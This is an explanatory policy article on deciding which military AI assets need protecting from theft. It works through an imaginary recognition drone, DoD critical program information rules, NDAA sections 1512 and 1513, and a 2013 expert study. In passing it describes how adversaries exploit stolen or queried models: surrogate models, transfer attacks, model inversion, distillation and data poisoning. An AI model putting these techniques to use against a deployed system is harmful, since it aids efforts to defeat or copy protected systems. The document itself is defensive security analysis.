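# Deciding what to protect from theft in military AI programmes: training data, models and weapon systems

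## What a military AI programme has that is worth stealing

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets in video, steer drones when radio links fail and sort intelligence reports. Most of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself until its answers fit a large set of examples, rather than following rules written by engineers. A military programme that uses machine learning has three kinds of asset that an adversary might want: the training examples, the trained model, and the weapons, vehicles and sensors on which the model runs.

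No programme can guard all of these equally well. Encryption requires money and computing power, locked rooms slow engineers down, and a drone kept in storage for fear of capture is useless. Programmes therefore have to decide which assets matter most. Most published procedures for deciding are American, and they are based on what the US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since 2025, terms critical program information, meaning the elements of a system that give forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine that advantage. Compromise means any loss of control over an asset that lets an adversary read, copy, test or alter it.

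As an example, an imaginary programme builds a small four-rotor drone with a daylight camera and an infrared sensor. An onboard chip runs a model that picks out military vehicles in the video (tanks, artillery, air-defence launchers, supply trucks) and marks them on the operator's screen. Because the model runs on the aircraft, the drone can keep following a vehicle after jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine already flies drones much like this one.

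### From footage to a file on the aircraft

In Ukraine, a team called Avengers, now part of the defence ministry, began collecting footage to train AI models in 2022, using fixed cameras along main roads, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, their vehicles stopped driving past those cameras, and the models trained on the road footage lost much of their use. The team turned to drone video, where the same tank appears from above, at varying sizes and resolutions. The collection has since grown to 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, the country's battle-management system, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, an August 2026 release from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine.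 Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors supply the images, according to *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, a UK government press release from the same month.

Before a frame is much use for teaching a model to name vehicles, someone has to draw a box round each vehicle and write down what it is. This is slow work, and the Ukrainian ministry did not have the staff for it, so volunteers and private companies did much of the labelling. CSIS describes the written standards that kept their work consistent, which covered resolution, season and metadata (details such as time and place that a camera stores with a picture). The frames and their labels make up the training data, which means the examples, with any labels, that a model learns from. In the imaginary programme, too, many people outside the core team have handled the pictures before training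 starts.

The model is a long chain of arithmetic that takes the pixel values of a frame and produces boxes, each with a vehicle type and a confidence score. It can be written as y = f(x, w), where x is the frame and y is the output. The design, f, fixes which calculations happen in which order. The weights, w, are the numbers inside the model (often millions of them) that, with the design, determine its output for a given input. Engineers choose the design, and training sets the weights. The training program runs a labelled frame through the model, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for each frame, going through the whole collection many times. Nobody writes rules about turrets or tracks, so the finished model's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of examples.

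Like many of the Ukrainian engineers in the CSIS report, the imaginary programme's staff adapt an open-source vision model. Theirs was originally trained on everyday photographs, and they train it further on the vehicle frames.

Before release, developers test the model on pictures they kept out of training. Avengers built a separate test set of difficult cases, such as a particular tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes or beneath an anti-drone net. A thief might want this set for its own sake, because it shows which disguises worry the owner and, if the test scores are stored with it, which ones fool the model.

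Ukrainian firms favour small models trained on small datasets, because cheap chips can run them and engineers can retrain them quickly. They sell each model as part of a module, a chip with its software and sometimes a camera, usually smaller than a bar of soap. In the imaginary programme, a technician copies the weights, which are a file, onto each drone's chip along with the software that carries out the design. Once forces are using the drone, it counts as a fielded system, which means any weapon, vehicle, sensor or command system in use, together with the model it carries or calls on. By then the same file is on the training computers, the laptops that load the chips, and every aircraft, including wrecks left on the ground.

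### Three reasons to steal

An adversary might steal from this programme to copy the drone's ability, to find ways to defeat the drone, or to learn secrets that the assets happen to contain. One theft can serve all three purposes, but the best asset to steal depends on the purpose.

Stolen weights are the quickest to exploit, because a thief who has the weights file and the model's design can run the recogniser on its own chips almost at once. The training data take longer to exploit but offer more, because the thief can train a model of its own design, for its own cameras, and keep retraining it. Such data are also hard to obtain legitimately. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that a dataset like its own is "virtually impossible for private companies to build". The ministry is advertising its platform there, but *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*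 (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at a US contractor and at West Point, also describes military training data as proprietary and often costly to acquire. A thief who takes the aircraft gets the airframe, the camera, the chip and perhaps the weights file. According to CSIS, an adversary can replicate drone hardware in a matter of weeks, and Ukrainian developers encrypt the onboard software so that it takes longer to copy.

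The programme trained its drone to find the adversary's vehicles, so the adversary would have limited use for a copy. A copy is worth more if both armies drive the same types, as Russia and Ukraine do with the Soviet-designed T-72, or if the thief can add pictures of the other side's equipment to the stolen training data.

An adversary trying to defeat the drone owns the vehicles that the model is supposed to find, and can repaint them, cover them or build decoys. If it has the weights, its engineers can test a new net or paint scheme against the actual model as often as they like, without flying anything or alerting anyone. With a working captured drone, they can run the same tests through the real camera, even if they can't extract the weights from the chip, and they can also learn the limits of its sensors. The training data help less directly, by showing which vehicles, seasons and viewing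 angles the examples cover and which they leave out, and by allowing the adversary to train a stand-in for the model.

Such a stand-in is usually called a surrogate model, which an adversary builds to imitate a model it cannot examine directly. The adversary might train it on stolen frames, similar frames gathered elsewhere, or outputs collected from the original model. Shumaker and colleagues mention that an attacker could also reconstruct features of the training images from a trained model (model inversion) and then train a surrogate on the reconstructions. A surrogate lets the adversary practise attacks, because an input that fools one model has some tendency to fool another, which researchers call transfer. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists transfer among the ways to attack a model whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. The attacker develops a deceptive picture using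 a different model that it can fully inspect, then presents the picture to the target. Because a surrogate only approximates the target, a net that hides a tank from the surrogate may not hide it from the real drone.

Most of the secrets are in the training data. A frame of an air-defence launcher also shows that somebody had a camera there, at what height, and how sharp a picture it took. If the metadata are still attached, they may give the place and time as well. Avengers used metadata this way to locate Russian equipment. The labels list what the owner wants to find. Shumaker and colleagues judge that such data could give an adversary insight into capabilities, intentions, vulnerabilities and operational plans.

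Ukraine's own precautions fit that judgement. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reported that Ukraine agreed to share its data with Germany in April 2026 and with Britain in August. But the ministry anonymises the data and delays their release to avoid endangering personnel who are still fighting, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. British firms must work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. These precautions are better evidence of what Ukraine fears than of what a thief would learn, but Ukraine accepts the inconvenience even though it is at war and wants its partners to make progress.

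The weights contain much less of this in readable form. A thief can often read the list of vehicle types that the model can name, and may be able to partly reconstruct the training images through model inversion. A captured drone may hold more, such as its radio equipment, its planned route and any video still in its memory.

### Theft, tampering and the missing alarm

Theft leaves an asset unchanged, while tampering alters it, and NIST classifies the two kinds of attack separately. It defines a privacy compromise as a leak of restricted information about a model's training data, weights or architecture (its design), and an integrity violation as an attack that makes the model perform against its intended purpose. Someone who adds pictures of tanks labelled as trucks to the drone's training data commits an integrity violation called poisoning, and can do so without stealing anything.

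Copying and alteration also call for different safeguards. A programme can detect an altered file by comparing its digital fingerprint with an earlier one. This check can't detect copying, because copying leaves the original unchanged. But theft can make later attacks easier. NIST points out that seeing the data, code or weights may be crucial for mounting stronger attacks, even for someone who cannot modify them.

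Copying a model's weights is harder to detect than stealing a missile, which leaves a gap in the stock count. The owner still has the weights, the drones fly as before, and the only trace may be a line in a network log that nobody reads. Recovering a stolen copy does not undo the theft, because there may be others. The most serious risk is that the owner may keep relying on a recognition model that the adversary has spent months testing camouflage nets against. An operator who loses an aircraft at least knows that it did not return, though not always whether it burned or came down intact in enemy territory.

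Stolen files do lose value over time. CSIS reports that recognition models need continual updates from real-world data as the other side changes its camouflage. A thief can therefore learn less and less about the drone now in the air from a copy of last year's weights. The secrets in the frames age at a different rate. The resolution of a sensor stays just as useful to a thief while the sensor is in service, but a camera position is worth little a year after the owner abandoned it.

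### Models that the military buys

The drone's recogniser is small, does one job, and belongs to the programme that made it. A good deal of military AI now uses large general models instead, like those behind ChatGPT, which can write, summarise, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A company trains such a model on a very large amount of text and images, and armed forces buy access and adapt it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that DoD uses these commercial models on both classified systems and unclassified tools, sometimes in versions tuned for government. After a dispute with one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, the department has been spreading the work over several others.

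One difference is ownership. The drone programme holds its own vehicle frames, finished weights and aircraft. When the military buys a model, the company that sells it holds most of the training data and often the original weights. The military adds examples for tuning, standing instructions and documents that the model can consult. These additions are tiny compared with the rest, but they probably contain most of the military secrets.

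Models also differ in how easily outsiders can access them. An outsider can hardly query a drone's recognition model without first obtaining a drone. But a company may sell the public a model closely related to the one it supplies to the military, and an adversary can query that model for the price of a subscription. With enough answers, the adversary can train a new model to copy the original's abilities without stealing the model file, which is called distillation. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reported a warning about distillation from the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA, which described the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted".

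Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argued in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that an adversary could also look for a military model's weaknesses by downloading the public model it was built from and studying where that model goes wrong. Adapting a model to a new task changes only a small part of it, so they thought the weaknesses would likely survive in the military version. They thought that models developed in secure settings might be much safer, but correspondingly more expensive. They did not test this argument experimentally, and it concerned the downloadable models of 2019, whereas outsiders can query many of today's commercial models but not inspect them. It still applies rather well to the small drone, because the programme built its recogniser on an open-source vision model, which an adversary can download without stealing anything.

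## Listing the assets

Before a programme can decide what to protect, it needs a list of everything a thief could take. Such a list is hard to complete because a programme usually has more copies of its files than anyone remembers, and an asset left off it is protected only by chance.

### The list in American law

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets American defence policy, the US Congress told DoD to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. Congress defined those systems broadly, to include every component involved in development and deployment. Its examples were source code, numerical parameters such as weights, details of the methods and algorithms behind the system, the data used in development, and software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy.

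All of these exist in the drone programme. The source code includes the programs that train the model and the ones that run it on the chip. The methods include the order in which engineers feed in daylight and infrared frames. Development data means the labelled frames and, on a natural reading, the test pictures. The evaluation software runs the model on the test pictures and counts its mistakes. A thief who stole it could learn which tests the programme runs and what score counts as a pass.

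The rules would bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under an agreement with DoD, including a cloud company with a DoD contract to keep the drone programme's backups. If the drone's manufacturer hires a labelling firm that has no agreement with DoD, the rules may not cover that firm unless DoD requires the manufacturer to include them in its contract with the firm.

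Section 1513 requires security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy, giving priority to the most capable AI systems. The strictest rules should give protection similar to that of national security systems, a US legal category that includes systems for intelligence and military command. A company that only stores a dataset should face different requirements from one that trains models.

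DoD must also weigh the benefits of security against the harm from slowing development. If security checks add a week to each update of the drone's model, the aircraft fly that week with a model that hasn't been trained on the enemy's latest camouflage. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, compared this requirement with a January 2026 strategy memo from the defence secretary, which contains the line "speed wins". They expect DoD to lean towards speed, and they urge Congress to check that DoD weighs security against speed rigorously.

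It is hard to tell how far DoD has got. Congress set no deadline for the framework, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *CMMC for AI?*, and asked only for a status update by 16 June 2026. A neighbouring section, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave DoD 180 days to produce a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as data leakage, tampering and model extraction (copying a model by querying it). DoD also had to send Congress a report on current practice by 31 August. It still owed that report about three weeks before the deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. As of early December 2026, none of these four documents seems to be public. DoD may have sent the update and the report to Congress privately, since the law does not require it to publish either.

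Congress wanted DoD to build the framework by extending existing schemes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which DoD uses to check how well contractors protect its information. In July 2026, DoD suspended the phase of CMMC that would have brought in outside assessors and began reviewing the whole scheme (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Contractors still assess themselves, and the government assesses some of them.

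Two of the complaints Harper reported matter when listing assets. Contractors objected that DoD marks sensitive unclassified information inconsistently. A labelling firm will struggle to list the sensitive frames it holds if the office that sent them marked only some batches. DoD's chief information officer said that CMMC dealt with data and did not address the resilience of production lines. In the drone programme, the production line includes the machine that copies the weights onto the chips.

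### What else belongs on the list

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, divides the data side of AI into seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, application programming interfaces (APIs) and software development kits (SDKs). An API lets another program send the model an input and collect the output. An SDK is ready-made code that helps other companies build the model into their products. Sherman concedes that neither is data, but includes them because so much data passes through them.

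Three of the seven assets overlap, since a model consists of its architecture and its weights. Listing them separately is still useful for the drone because its architecture is largely public and its weights are secret. The interfaces and kits are easy to overlook. If the programme sells its chip module to several airframe makers, as Ukrainian firms do, each maker needs instructions for connecting it. Someone who obtained a module and the instructions could feed the module pictures of their own choosing.

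Separating test data from training data may be the most useful part of Sherman's scheme. He suggests that a government agency might save its most sensitive and realistic examples for testing. The Avengers test set, which includes difficult cases, fits this description. Each of its few thousand pictures could therefore be more sensitive than a typical frame among the millions in the training set, and an inventory with a single line for "data" would hide that difference.

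Sherman also warns against focusing on one component at a time. About seven or eight years before he wrote, people in Washington were preoccupied with the quantity of training data. Their attention then moved to weights, although training data still mattered. A single programme can make the same mistake if, for instance, it encrypts its weights after a news story about model theft but leaves the labels on a shared drive.

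Neither list deals fully with know-how. Congress included "details of any methods and algorithms", which suggests documents, but much of what a team knows is never written down. The research organisation RAND examines this problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. They may concern training, later refinement, or running the finished model cheaply and quickly. The definition excludes public knowledge, model weights and raw data.

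An engineer can give away a small insight in a sentence or two. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that even some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. One training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the heads of the people who devised it, so a thief could hack the code repository, steal the document or get an engineer to describe it. The experts rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker in the study.

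Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen weights and stolen insights differ in value to a thief, who can run the weights immediately but can apply an insight to one model after another, given enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. They wrote about frontier AI companies, whose methods may be worth billions of dollars. The drone team mostly adapts public methods, so its entry under this heading might be short. It might consist of a way to shrink the model to fit a cheap chip and still detect distant vehicles, and a way to choose which new frames to label. The best way to list these insights is probably to name the people who know them, including those who have left, and the documents that describe them.

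### Tracing the copies

DoD (2025) gives more practical advice in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*. It tells system owners to identify the types of information that their system handles and trace each type through its life cycle, from creation to disposal. Both tasks are part of DoD's standard risk procedure, and the guide tells owners to complete them as early as possible. Most of the guide is guidance that parts of DoD can adapt. It doesn't apply to systems already in operation, though DoD encourages owners to use it when they upgrade those systems.

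An owner finds the copies of an asset by tracing its life cycle. In the drone programme, a frame starts on a memory card in an aircraft. A soldier copies it to a laptop and sends it to the programme's server, and the data team passes it to a labelling firm, which returns it with boxes and names added. The training computers read it, and every night a backup program copies it to another building. If someone deletes the frame from the server a year later, copies may remain in five other places.

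DoD also wants records of where data came from and how reliable they are, because these help owners judge how sensitive the data and the resulting system are. In the drone programme, such a record would list the unit, camera, date and labelling firm for each batch of frames. Owners could also use it to identify who else probably has a copy, since suppliers tend to keep their originals. The record needs its own entry in the inventory because it shows which units filmed what, and where, which makes it worth stealing too.

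Owners should also consider what information reveals in combination. DoD wants security staff, data scientists, data owners and the officials who decide on classification to discuss this together. One picture of an air-defence launcher may reveal very little, but forty thousand, sorted by place and date, could show where a unit kept its cameras and when it moved them. A count of frames by vehicle type could show that the programme has hardly any pictures of a particular launcher, so the model probably recognises it badly. The inventory should therefore list whole collections as well as the files in them.

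The guide covers a working system's inputs and outputs as well as its training data. The drone's output is still worth protecting after the flight, because a screen recording shows the video and the model's answers together, which is what an adversary needs to train a surrogate model. DoD recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least whenever the system comes up for re-authorisation, in case they contain new types of information. It also recommends keeping models in a secure central store, which makes listing easier because any copy outside the store is an exception that someone has to explain.

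For the drone programme, the finished list might look like this.

| Asset | Where copies sit | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video and its metadata | Memory cards, ground stations, unit laptops, programme server | Drone units, data team |
| Labelled frames and labelling rules | Training server, labelling firm's computers | Data team, contractors, any ally with access |
| Records of where each batch came from | Spreadsheets, delivery notes | Data team, the units that sent the video |
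| Test pictures, scores and evaluation software | Test server, reports to buyers | Test team, procurement office |
| Records of known failures | Bug reports, emails, operators' complaints, slides | Engineers, operators, managers |
| Source code and model design | Code repository, engineers' laptops | Engineers, maker of the chip module |
| Know-how | Scripts, notes, chat messages, people's memories | Current and former staff |
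| Name of the public model the team started from | Code, documentation, job adverts | Engineers and anyone they have told |
| Weights, in every version | Model store, training computers, loading laptops, every aircraft | Engineers, factory, drone units, whoever finds a wreck |
| Interface and connection instructions | Airframe makers' computers | Several manufacturers |
| Recorded output | Screen recordings, flight logs | Drone units, analysts |
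| Aircraft, cameras, sensors and chips | Depots, repair shops, front line, crash sites | Drone units, repair firms, possibly the enemy |
| Backups of all the files above | Second building, cloud storage | IT staff, cloud company |

Records of known failures are probably the easiest asset to leave off the list, because engineers think of bug reports as a chore. An adversary who reads that the model misses tanks under wet netting can use that information the same day, without having the model's weights, the training frames or the drone.

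The list includes the name of the public base model, even though anyone can download the model itself, because an adversary who knows the name can search that model for weaknesses the military system may have inherited. An engineer could reveal the name in a job advert without thinking of it as a leak.

The programme's staff can't search a contractor's computers, so they have to ask each firm which copies it holds, get the answer in writing, and ask again when the contract ends. Deciding which entries count as critical is a separate step, and it goes badly if the list is incomplete.

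### How lists fail

*Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) is still the best public account of such failures. In this partly redacted report, the inspector general, DoD's internal auditor, examined how the department tracked and protected its AI work.

DoD did not have a reliable list of its AI projects, partly because its staff disagreed about what counted as AI. In April 2019 the auditors asked 23 parts of the department what AI projects they had, and compared the answers with a list that DoD's cost-assessment office had begun compiling a year earlier. The office's list included projects that had already ended. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager called a missile project an AI project, while the project's own manager said it was not AI because it followed predefined flight formations. The auditors wanted a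 standard definition. RAND had concluded in 2019 that one would not help DoD identify its AI investments, because the technology was changing too fast. For listing assets, the auditors had the better case, since a project can easily drop off a list when its managers disagree about whether it is AI.

Staff were also unsure what to protect within a project. The lead engineer on an Army project told the auditors that his biggest governance problem was the lack of a classification guide. He found it hard to tell when public information used to develop AI became DoD data that needed more protection. The auditors' published examples of information that might warrant protection include failure rates, countermeasures, spare parts and supply plans, which an engineer would probably not call AI data.

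The auditors then inspected AI projects at the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force and at two contractors, and found security weaknesses at all six. Two of the services and one contractor did not consistently enforce strong passwords or a second proof of identity at login. One contractor did not scan its network for vulnerabilities because it had not set a date for installing the scanning software. The other scanned for viruses but skipped the subfolders. Its administrator had set workstations to lock after 15 minutes of inactivity but never checked that the setting worked, and the workstations did not lock. At a Marine Corps site, the auditors found the master key to the server room on a desk. The key opened the door without the electronic card that staff were supposed to use. The chief analyst said he had forgotten to lock the key away.

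Several of these lapses came from decisions about what was worth protecting. The Air Force administrator thought the systems needed no automatic lock because the project used only public data. The team planned to move to a more secure network if the data became sensitive. The Army and Navy teams also said they weren't yet using sensitive DoD data, though the Navy expected to and the Army said it might. The auditors worried that sensitive data would arrive before anyone tightened the controls. That worry seems right for machine learning, where a team may start with public pictures and add military ones a batch at a time. No single batch is certain to prompt an update to the list of assets, so the drone programme should review the list on fixed dates and whenever a new source of data arrives.

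The audit is limited evidence because it covered six sites, too few to represent a department of DoD's size, and found opportunities for theft rather than actual thefts. The Navy also disputed the finding about its physical security, arguing that its system's security category did not require the missing control.

The teams fixed some of the problems quickly. The contractor with the faulty virus scans and screen locks corrected both, and the auditors confirmed the changes. The Marine Corps said it had begun enforcing strong passwords on its closed network and checking the servers daily. But when the audit came out in June 2020, the auditors had closed only three of their 34 recommendations. DoD had agreed to act on another 23, and eight were unresolved, including those for a standard definition of AI and a classification guide for AI data. It is unclear how many DoD has completed since then.

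DoD's count of its AI projects does seem to have improved. The office that then coordinated DoD's AI work promised twice-yearly reviews of all AI projects, and by February 2026 DoD was reporting 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. Such a count might list the drone's recogniser as a single use even if nobody knew how many laptops held its weights.

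## Deciding which assets count as critical

Most of the files on the drone programme's list would be of little use to an adversary. DoD identifies the important ones through three analyses: a search for critical program information (CPI), a review of which information needs classification or restricted distribution, and a search for components whose failure would ruin the mission. An asset can matter greatly in one analysis and not appear in the others. AI assets are prone to this because DoD wrote its current definition of CPI to protect equipment that an enemy might capture and take apart.

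### What the definition covers

DoD's governing instruction, *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), defines CPI as "U.S. capability elements that contribute to the warfighters' technical advantage" and whose compromise would undermine American military superiority. These elements may include, among other things, software algorithms and specific hardware "residing on the system", its training equipment or its maintenance equipment. DoD still listed the instruction as current in September 2026. Its latest listed change, from October 2020, only updated an official's title.

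The phrase "training equipment" almost certainly means simulators and other equipment for teaching people, not the computers that train a model. A simulator on which drone operators practise would probably hold a copy of the model's weights, though, so the definition would cover that copy.

DoD's *Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022) lists twelve things that are not CPI:

- personal information
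- health information
- financial information
- logistics information
- operational information, such as waypoints and target locations
- a system's performance, vulnerabilities or weaknesses
- designs
- manufacturing details
- unmodified commercial technology
- multi-level security products, which keep data of different classifications apart on one system
- cross-domain products, which move data between networks of different classification
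- cryptographic products

DoD gives four reasons for leaving these items out, any one of which is enough. The first is that the item is not a capability. The second is that losing it would not give the adversary technology that would strengthen its own forces. The third is that losing it would not give the adversary technology it could study for weaknesses to use against US forces. The fourth is that the item does not "live on" the weapon, its training or maintenance equipment, or other finished supporting equipment.

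Some of these exclusions look odd when applied to the drone programme's list of assets. For example, the record of the drone's known failures isn't CPI because it describes weaknesses, even though an adversary could use it on the day of the theft. DoD doesn't regard such records as harmless, and points out that they may be classified or controlled for other reasons, but the CPI label has a narrower purpose.

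Randy Woods, the Pentagon's director of systems security engineering and anti-tamper, told a defence industry conference that DoD had wanted a specific term, critical program information (CPI), for technical advantage that is on the system and open to reverse engineering (Woods 2022, *Critical Program Information Identification*). Once staff identify CPI, they have to consider anti-tamper, engineering that deters, delays, detects or responds to attempts to reverse-engineer a system. It can help protect a chip inside a captured drone, but it would do very little for a folder of labelled frames on a laboratory server. Anti-tamper also costs money, and Woods's slides include the industry complaint that "unnecessary anti-tamper hurts the warfighter" by using up funds that could buy new equipment.

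But DoD does not apply one definition consistently. The term dates from 1997. By 2023 it appeared in more than 100 DoD documents, according to *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (Woods, 2023). Some used the 2015 definition, some the 2008 definition, and some a wording that matched neither. In 2022, the rules on transferring technology abroad still used the 2008 wording, which extends to information about "applications, capabilities, processes, and end-items". A training dataset fits that wording much better than it fits the 2015 definition. An official reviewing a sale to an ally could therefore treat a dataset as CPI that an anti-tamper engineer would not.

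### From technology areas to an approved list

The Defense Acquisition University teaches the people who buy DoD's equipment. Its *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* sets out three steps for identifying CPI.

Staff start by working out where the United States leads. They compare American and foreign technology, read any classification guides that apply to the system, and search a secret database of items that other programmes have identified as CPI. If the system is for export, they also check the licence conditions. From these sources they derive thresholds, which are levels of performance beyond what anyone can buy commercially or what adversaries already have. For a radar, the threshold might be the smallest target it can detect. For the drone, it might be the ability to recognise a tank under a net from two kilometres away, using a chip that costs a few hundred dollars. DoD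 keeps much of this material on restricted networks, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has set a threshold for recognition software.

Next, staff break the system into parts and check which of them exceed a threshold. Early in a programme the parts are requirements on paper, such as "identify vehicles at night", and later they are hardware and software. DAU advises going down to the lowest level possible, so that staff list a particular piece of software rather than "the drone". In the imaginary programme, staff exclude the airframe, camera and chip because they are ordinary commercial products, and the recogniser's design because it is largely public. That leaves the weights and any custom software that lets them run quickly on a cheap chip.

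Finally, the programme manager approves the list. Staff enter it in the program protection plan and the attached anti-tamper plan. The program protection plan also records how the programme will protect each item and the consequences of its loss. The official who decides whether the programme may move to its next stage approves both plans, and staff add the items to the secret database.

The team may also conclude in writing that the system has no CPI, which is a real possibility for the drone. DAU suggests that an element may be CPI if it gives a clear technological advantage in combat or if another programme has already identified it as CPI. It may also qualify if it involves a method that is unique to the United States, has no substitute and is critical to performance. Ukrainian firms already sell modules that do much the same job as the drone's. If the enemy has an equally good recogniser,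 the weights do not exceed any threshold and need no anti-tamper protection. To count the weights as CPI, the team would have to show by testing that its model does better.

If another programme has already identified similar CPI, the two programmes have to agree on how much risk to accept. DoD calls this horizontal protection. If a missile programme copies the drone's weights, for example, it inherits the CPI and must check whether the existing protection is enough for a missile, which may land intact in places the drone never reaches. Without this check, a thief could target whichever programme guards the file less carefully. The rule works less well for data. If the missile team trained its own model on the drone programme's frames, the two models might share many weaknesses, but a database of CPI would probably not link them.

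DoD's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2020) makes the lead systems engineer responsible for writing the protection plan. The engineer must update it after any contract award and whenever a significant threat or compromise is discovered. The Department of the Air Force's supplement of the same title (2022) extends the requirement to prototypes and demonstrations, so even a small experimental Air Force drone project would need a plan. The Army has its own regulation, which *Technology and Program Protection* (Rhoades and Quigley, 2025) describes as recently updated.

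DoD wants staff to reassess CPI before each major decision and technical review, throughout the system's service, and during software or hardware updates. It isn't practical for a drone team that retrains its model every week to repeat the whole analysis each time. The team could instead agree in advance on which changes require a reassessment, such as a new sensor, a new type of vehicle, or a free public model that performs as well as its own. Such a public model could appear within months and put the team's weights back below the threshold. Removing an item from the list is difficult because the 2015 instruction doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so, as Woods pointed out in 2023.

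### The 2013 test of the definition

Two teams that follow these steps may still produce different lists for the same system. Geoff Donatelli, an engineer at the missile maker Raytheon, was worried that this was happening, and his paper *Critical Program Information (CPI) Test Vector* (2013) tried to measure how well the definition of CPI used at the time worked. He noted that contractors regularly identified more CPI than the Army's own research protection centre did.

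Donatelli drew up 29 candidate items to test the edges of the definition. They included a unique tracking algorithm, the accuracy of a weapon, encryption keys, a manufacturing process and an ordinary commercial chip. In February 2013, at a meeting of anti-tamper specialists, he asked 26 experts from government and industry which of the items were CPI. (Some items drew 27 votes.) The experts answered by "gut feel", without a definition. He gave government votes a weight of 80% and the votes of contractors with experience of identifying CPI 20%. An item counted as critical if its weighted share of yes votes was above half, and 16 of the 29 items qualified.

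Donatelli then compared the experts' verdicts with the results of applying three definitions. The first, the 2008 definition, covered any element whose compromise could seriously degrade a mission, shorten a system's useful life in combat, reduce technological advantage or significantly alter the programme's direction. It also covered anything that would let an adversary defeat, counter, copy or reverse-engineer the technology. The second combined this definition with DoD's acquisition guidebook of the time. The third was a proposal from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade body. When a definition was ambiguous about an item, Donatelli scored the item as a no.

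| Definition | Critical items found, of 16 | Other items wrongly flagged, of 13 | Total disagreements with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 definition alone | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 2008 definition with the guidebook | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| NDIA proposal | 14 | 3 | 5 |

Adding the official guidebook to the definition made the overall result slightly worse. It caught two more critical items but also flagged three more that the experts had rejected, partly because a line in the guidebook suggested that anything for export should count. The definition alone flagged the ordinary commercial chip because such a chip can be critical to a military system, although none of the 25 experts who voted on it thought it was CPI.

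Donatelli's results for two descriptions of a unique, high-performance tracking algorithm bear directly on recognition software. Only one description mentioned that the algorithm's compromise could lead to countermeasures. The experts judged both critical, by 25 votes to 1 with the mention and 22 to 5 without it. The 2008 definition classed the algorithm as critical only when the description mentioned countermeasures, so its result seems to have depended more on the wording than on the algorithm.

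The benchmark is only opinion, and some of its results depend on very few people. Target locations and a drone's waypoints each got 11 yes votes and 15 no votes, but only target locations counted as critical, because they had one more yes vote from government, where votes carried more weight. DoD has since excluded both by name.

Donatelli's treatment of ambiguity also affected the scores. All 25 experts who voted on a radar module that exceeded an official threshold called it critical, but he recorded a miss for the 2008 definition because he found its wording unclear. A more lenient reading would have raised that definition's score. He also worked for a contractor and presented the results at a conference of the contractors' trade association, whose proposal won. These ties are a reason for caution about the ranking, but he published the votes and his reasons for each item, so anyone can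 check them.

DoD adopted the current definition two years later, so the scores don't apply to it. The current rules would miss at least two items that the same experts judged critical, the target locations and a unique manufacturing process, because the exclusions now cover them. None of the 29 items was a trained model or a training dataset, so the study gives no direct evidence about AI.

Its more general finding, that experienced people disagree about what CPI is, has held up better. In 2022, Woods still listed industry's complaint that identification is "often not accurate, consistent, or repeatable". The drone programme could guard against this with little effort by having two people sort the asset list separately and compare their answers.

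### Applying the definition to weights and data

If the recogniser is better than anything on sale or in enemy hands, the weights on the aircraft fit the current definition of CPI well. They are custom software on a weapon system, they give forces an advantage, and an enemy who recovers a drone could copy or study them. The weights can still count even though they are numbers and DoD's example is "software algorithms", because DoD does not limit CPI to its examples and the algorithm can't recognise anything without the weights.

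The same file is also on the training computers and on the laptops that load the chips. Woods discussed almost this situation in 2023, using the example of a chip that engineers configure after manufacture. He said that CPI can exist on the developer's computer, on the device that programs the chip and on the chip itself, but that only the CPI on the chip is a candidate for anti-tamper. Before then, computer security, locked rooms and staff vetting protect it. He also said that CPI exists from the start of a programme. By that reasoning, the weights are CPI wherever they are. However, the guidebook's test is whether an item is on the equipment, which suggests that the other copies are not CPI, and Woods was partly proposing how DoD should clarify its policy. For the drone programme, the safer course is to treat every copy as CPI, since a thief gets the same file from a laptop as from an aircraft.

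Training data fit much less well. Two of DoD's four reasons for exclusion don't apply to the frames, because a thief could use them to train a model or to look for gaps in what the drone has learned. But one reason is enough to exclude them, and the frames stay in a laboratory, with no copy on the aircraft. They are also arguably not a capability, because pictures can't find a tank by themselves.

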